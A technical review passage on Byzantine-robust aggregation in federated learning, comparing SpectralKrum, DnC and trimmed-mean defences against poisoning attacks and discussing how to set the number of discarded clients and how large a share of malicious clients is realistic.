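DnC computes its direction from the current round's updates, which include the malicious ones. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, instead use the server's last 50 aggregates. They argue that these mostly lie near a low-dimensional subspace that describes the normal course of training. In each round, the server projects the new updates onto this subspace and selects several using Krum scores computed from the projections. It then removes any selected update that lies too far from the subspace and averages the rest. Because the server stores only aggregates, the method works even if clients never return.

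If past aggregates in the ten-client example lie along the horizontal axis, Krum's scores exclude the attackers at (−1, 0). The second filter removes the unusual clients because they are 5 away from the axis, and the result is (1, 0). This exclusion reinforces itself, because aggregates without those clients never add their direction to the subspace.

Tripathi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a small network and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, so some clients held only a few classes. The server drew 10 of 100 clients per round, and two were malicious. The table shows accuracy averaged over all rounds.

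| Attack | SpectralKrum | DnC-PMF | DnC-Cluster | Multi-Krum | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 51.6% | 46.5% | 51.7% | 57.8% |
| Sign flipping | 49.7% | 50.9% | 19.7% | 50.9% | 52.1% |
| Label flipping | 39.0% | 50.5% | 50.4% | 50.4% | 57.1% |
| "Min-max" | 48.7% | 50.9% | 47.1% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Buffer drift | 47.5% | 49.8% | 47.1% | 47.5% | 54.7% |
| Adaptive steering | 49.7% | 51.1% | 24.7% | 51.0% | 39.6% |

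Two of the attacks target the subspace. In buffer drift, the attackers push gradually in one direction so that the stored aggregates come to include it. In adaptive steering, they estimate the subspace, put as much of their push as possible inside it, and keep the rest below the server's limit. Against adaptive steering, SpectralKrum scored about 10 points higher than the geometric median and far higher than ordinary Krum, which stayed between 26% and 28% throughout.

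SpectralKrum did worst against label flipping. Tripathi and colleagues explain that such updates can stay inside the normal subspace, where the second filter cannot detect them. They give the same explanation for "min-max", although their version of that attack subtracts a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, which makes it LIE. But SpectralKrum was more accurate under every attack except label flipping, including this one, than it was with no attack, so differences of a few points in this table mean little.

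The limit in the second filter may be too strict. The server sets it from past aggregates, but a single client's update varies more than an average of several. If every selected update exceeds the limit, the server keeps only the one closest to the subspace, which would waste most of the honest clients' work and could explain the low accuracy without attackers. (The printed settings are also inconsistent. Trimming 50 stored aggregates by a tenth at each end leaves 40, which cannot span the 50 dimensions requested. The text prescribes the coordinate-wise median in that case, but SpectralKrum's results differ from the median's, so the program must have done something else.)

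DnC-PMF outperforms SpectralKrum in every column of the paper's table, including the two subspace attacks, although the paper claims that SpectralKrum matches or exceeds it under those two. Adaptive steering lowered DnC-PMF's score by only half a point, yet the paper lists DnC-PMF among the rules that this attack evades.

These figures do not test the 2021 rule. Tripathi and colleagues credit DnC-PMF and DnC-Cluster to Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, but they cite a different title, and the 2021 paper contains neither method. They describe DnC-PMF once as filtering by the size of the projection, which resembles DnC, and once as "mixture filtering", which does not. DnC-Cluster groups the updates, a step that DnC lacks. Their paper gives no algorithm or settings for either method, and it mentions a "DnC attack", although DnC is a defence. At most, the results suggest that some form of spectral filtering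 can work on very uneven data when two clients in ten are malicious.

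## Choosing how many clients to discard

DnC discards c·m clients in each pass, even when no one is attacking. The server has to estimate m because the true number of malicious clients, called f below, is usually unknown. If m is too low, malicious clients stay in the average, and if it is too high, the server discards updates from honest clients.

### Too few or too many

Suppose each update is a single number. Eight honest clients send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, whose mean is 1.0, and two malicious clients each send −4. The mean of all ten is 0, so each malicious client has an outlier score of 16, while the highest honest score is 1.69. With c = 1, the result depends on m as follows.

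| m | Clients discarded | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 1 | One malicious | 0.44 |
| 2 | Both malicious | 1.00 |
| 3 | Both malicious, one honest | 0.96 |
| 4 | Both malicious, two honest | 0.92 |

Setting m one too low causes an error of 0.56, and setting it one too high causes an error of 0.04. The first error also has no upper limit, because when attackers outnumber the m discarded clients, at least one attacker stays in the aggregate no matter how extreme its update is. If the attackers send −400 and m is 1, the aggregate is −43.6.

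The spread of the honest updates limits the second error, discarding honest clients. By the bound given earlier, discarding a fifth of the honest clients moves the mean of the honest updates by at most 0.5σ, and discarding two fifths moves it by at most 0.8σ.

A high m does not help against attackers who stay below the noise. In the earlier example with fifty clients, ten attackers with a common offset of 3.5 shift the aggregate by about 0.9 when m = 10. When m = 20, they make up a third of the remaining clients and shift the aggregate by about 1.2.

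### Bounds on the two errors

In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) analysed both errors for robust rules in general. They call a rule robust to f Byzantine clients if, whatever those clients send, its squared bias is at most a fixed constant κ times the honest updates' variance summed over all coordinates.

For underestimates, they prove that a rule robust to m Byzantine clients may have no finite κ when the actual number, f, exceeds m. In their example, which uses the trimmed mean, the honest clients all send 0 and the f Byzantine clients send 1. The honest updates have no variance, so a rule with finite κ must return exactly 0, but the trimmed mean returns (f − m)/(n − 2m). With 16 clients, f = 4 and m = 3, that is 0.1. They also construct a training run in which the Byzantine clients send ever larger values and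 the model's error grows without limit.

Some rules avoid this problem, such as the median, which does not use m, but DnC has it too. In the same example, DnC discards three of the four 1s and returns 1/13, or about 0.08, and the growing values would also make its training run diverge.

For overestimates, Chen and colleagues prove that κ is at least m/(n − f − m). Suppose m of 16 clients send 1 and the rest send 0, with m = 4. A rule that tolerates four Byzantine clients must return 0, because all the 1s could be malicious. If every client is in fact honest, the true mean is 0.25 and the variance is 0.1875. The squared bias is then a third of the variance, which matches the bound of 4/12. (The paper's comment on this theorem gives the bound for f = 0 as m/(n − 2m), but its table correctly has m/(n − m).)

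With 50 clients, ten of them malicious, the bound rises from 0.33 at m = 10 to 1 at m = 20. A variant of Krum comes within a factor of 84 of the bound.

DnC also discards all the 1s in this example, so the lower bound applies to it too. The upper bound does not, because attackers can use decoys to make DnC's bias arbitrarily large even when m is exactly right.

Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients. Each Byzantine client sent random noise. The table gives accuracy for very uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1) and for nearly even data (a parameter of 10).

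| m | No attackers, uneven | No attackers, even | Four attackers, uneven | Four attackers, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 77.7% | 49.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

With four attackers, setting m to 3 instead of 4 reduced accuracy by 43 to 50 points. Setting it to 7 reduced accuracy by less than 2 points on evenly distributed data but by 11 on unevenly distributed data. The larger loss on uneven data agrees with the theory, in which the lasting error from an overestimate is proportional to how much the honest clients' gradients differ.

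DnC would probably lose less from overestimates than the trimmed mean did. At m = 7, the trimmed mean drops 14 of the 16 values in each coordinate, while DnC with one pass and c = 1 would still average nine clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on heterogeneous CIFAR10 data without attackers, accuracy was 86.1% for DnC and 86.6% for plain averaging. The underestimation result should apply more directly to DnC, since one client sending large enough noise can ruin any average that includes it.

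### Sampling changes the number every round

An operator who knows the share of malicious clients still doesn't know how many of them the server will draw in a given round. If 10 of 50 clients are malicious and the server draws 10, it draws two malicious clients on average. The table shows what happens with different fixed values of m, assuming that c = 1 and that the filter always removes malicious clients first.

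| m | Rounds with more than m malicious clients | Honest clients discarded per round, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2% | 2.0 |

Any fixed m will discard too many clients in some rounds or too few in others. Even m = 4, which leaves only six clients to average, is too low in 2% of rounds.

In the 2021 experiments with ten clients per round, DnC lost at most 4.1 points of accuracy. This evidence is limited because the adaptive attack in those tests requires every malicious client to pass the filter. If m is 2 and the server draws three malicious clients, they can do far more damage by all sending the same enormous update. The server discards two of them, and the third makes up an eighth of the average. Colluding attackers can tell when they have this opportunity, which occurs on average once every three rounds. Clipping long updates would limit the damage.

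*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) works out how many clients a server should draw per round, and how high to set m, so that with 99% probability no round of training contains more than m Byzantine clients. In one 500-round experiment on FEMNIST, 15 of the 150 clients were Byzantine. The server drew 26 clients per round and set m to 11, although a round contained only 2.6 Byzantine clients on average.

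In their experiments, 30 of 150 clients were Byzantine, and training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round, even though it set m to half the sample. They averaged each update with its nearest neighbours before taking a trimmed mean, so the exact minimum sample size may be different for DnC.

In the 2021 FEMNIST experiments, the server drew 60 of 3,400 writers in each of 1,500 rounds. If 20% of the writers were malicious and the server drew them at random, the formula would require m to be 29 (an exact calculation gives 27), and the server would discard nearly half the clients in every round. If m were 12, the expected number of malicious clients per round, about 42% of rounds would contain more than 12.

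Larger samples reduce the problem. If a server draws 1,000 clients from a very large pool in which 20% are malicious, nearly every round contains between 160 and 240 malicious clients, so setting m to 240 discards few honest updates.

### The filtering fraction as a safety margin

Only the product c·m affects the algorithm, so c is useful mainly as a margin on top of the estimate m. The unusual setting for FEMNIST, c = (n − 1)/n, provides no margin because it is always slightly below 1. It changes the number of discarded clients by at most one, which is small compared with the sampling standard deviation of about three clients.

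A value of c above 1 would make more sense. In their backdoor work, Tran and colleagues removed 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images. With c = 1.5, a server on FEMNIST would discard 18 clients, and the share of rounds with too many attackers would fall from 42% to about 2%. In a typical round, the server would discard six more honest updates.

### Letting the updates determine the number

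An iterative filter with a variance threshold removes the need to choose m. In the example with ten numbers, the honest variance is 0.035, and a threshold set at nine times that value is 0.315. The variance of all ten numbers is 4.0, so the filter would start removing clients. Once it had removed both attackers, the variance would fall to 0.035 and the filter would stop. If nobody had attacked, it would have removed no one.

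The server must instead know the variance of the honest updates, which may be no easier. Lee and colleagues point out that a server may have no clean updates to estimate it from, and would have to estimate it again at every training step. A cautious, high threshold also helps attacks such as HIDRA that stay just below it. RandEigen's convergence check does not use this threshold, but the algorithm's other stopping rules still depend on an assumed ε.

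Some evidence suggests that filters with thresholds tolerate bad guesses about ε. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) varied the assumed share of corrupted points from 1% to 46% while the true share was 20%. Most methods, including a filter based on the principal direction, had nearly the same error throughout. Given a low guess, another method removes fewer points per round but runs more rounds, until the data pass a test for corruption. DnC has no such test, so it cannot correct a low guess in this way.

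The corruption in this experiment may also have been mild. The trimmed mean did about as well with low guesses as with correct ones, but in Chen and colleagues' tests it collapsed when m was too low.

*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) offers a more general solution. It converts any robust estimator that needs a tight upper limit on ε into one that needs no limit, with essentially the same accuracy. But the conversion can only preserve a guarantee that the original estimator has, and DnC has no guarantee against decoys.

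The server could also sort the outlier scores and discard the clients above the largest gap. In the example with ten numbers, the scores fall from 16 to 1.69 after the second client, so the server would discard exactly the two attackers. It would need a minimum size for the gap, or it would discard at least one client in every round.

Cutting at the largest gap would fail in several of the earlier examples. Attackers who stay below the noise leave no gap. A decoy creates a gap just below its own score, so the server would discard the decoy and then have to recompute the direction to find the saboteur. If some honest clients hold unusual data, the largest gap can separate them from everyone else, and the server would discard them.

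Clustering methods also let the data determine the split, and they have similar weaknesses. According to the survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), one such method, which uses principal components, is suited to countering label flipping but has trouble with heterogeneous data, while another, based on a trimmed form of k-means clustering, is suited to countering attacks that change updates greatly.

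In SpectralKrum, Tripathi and colleagues combine the two approaches. The second filter sets its cut-off at the level that 98% of past aggregates stay below, but the Krum step still requires the number of malicious clients as an input.

### How many clients an attacker could control

Most experiments on DnC make 20% of clients malicious. *Back to the Drawing Board*, which the two designers of DnC wrote with two Google researchers, argues that this is far too high for large production systems. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of its clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.01% realistic for attackers who write their own updates, and at most 0.1% for those who only tamper with training data.

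Their argument rests mainly on cost. An attacker has to either buy and modify phones at about $25 each or rent or build a network of hacked devices, and then avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much access could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords. An insider who could control 10% or more of the clients could probably control the server as well, and then no aggregation rule would help.

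At $25 each, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million and 20% would cost $5 billion. In a federation of 1,000 phones, 20% would cost only $5,000, so the cost argument is much weaker for small systems. It also holds only if the operator can keep out simulated phones, a threat Xie and colleagues have since warned about. The argument doesn't cover malfunctions, since a faulty software release could affect many clients at once.

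Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it unlikely that attackers would write malicious updates when the clients are organisations such as banks and hospitals, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. However, in a federation of five hospitals, a single compromised hospital makes up 20% of the clients.

Their experiments support simple defences when few clients are malicious. With at most 1% of clients malicious, attacks usually lowered the accuracy of robust aggregation rules by less than one percentage point. Norm bounding did about as well as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. These tests did not include DnC.

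They also conclude that plain averaging is highly robust at realistic shares, but their measure flatters it. By their own account, a single malicious client can stop the model from learning anything further once the server draws it. If the server draws 50 clients and 0.01% are malicious, this takes about 200 rounds on average. Attack impact therefore mostly reflects how good the model had become by then. (The reported losses on FEMNIST are also inconsistent. The introduction gives 10 points for malicious updates and 2 for tampered data, while the results section gives about 2 and 5.)

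Later work has mostly kept the higher shares. Allouah and colleagues used 10% and 20%, Lee and colleagues 20%, and Chen and colleagues 25%. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which 5% of clients were enough for an effective attack, but those studies examine the damage 5% can do, not whether an attacker could control that many clients.

If Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimate is right, a large system needs a very small m. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients malicious, about one round in 80,000 includes two or more malicious clients, so m = 1 is enough. A server that assumed 20% were malicious would discard ten clients in every round, although only about one round in 200 includes any attacker.
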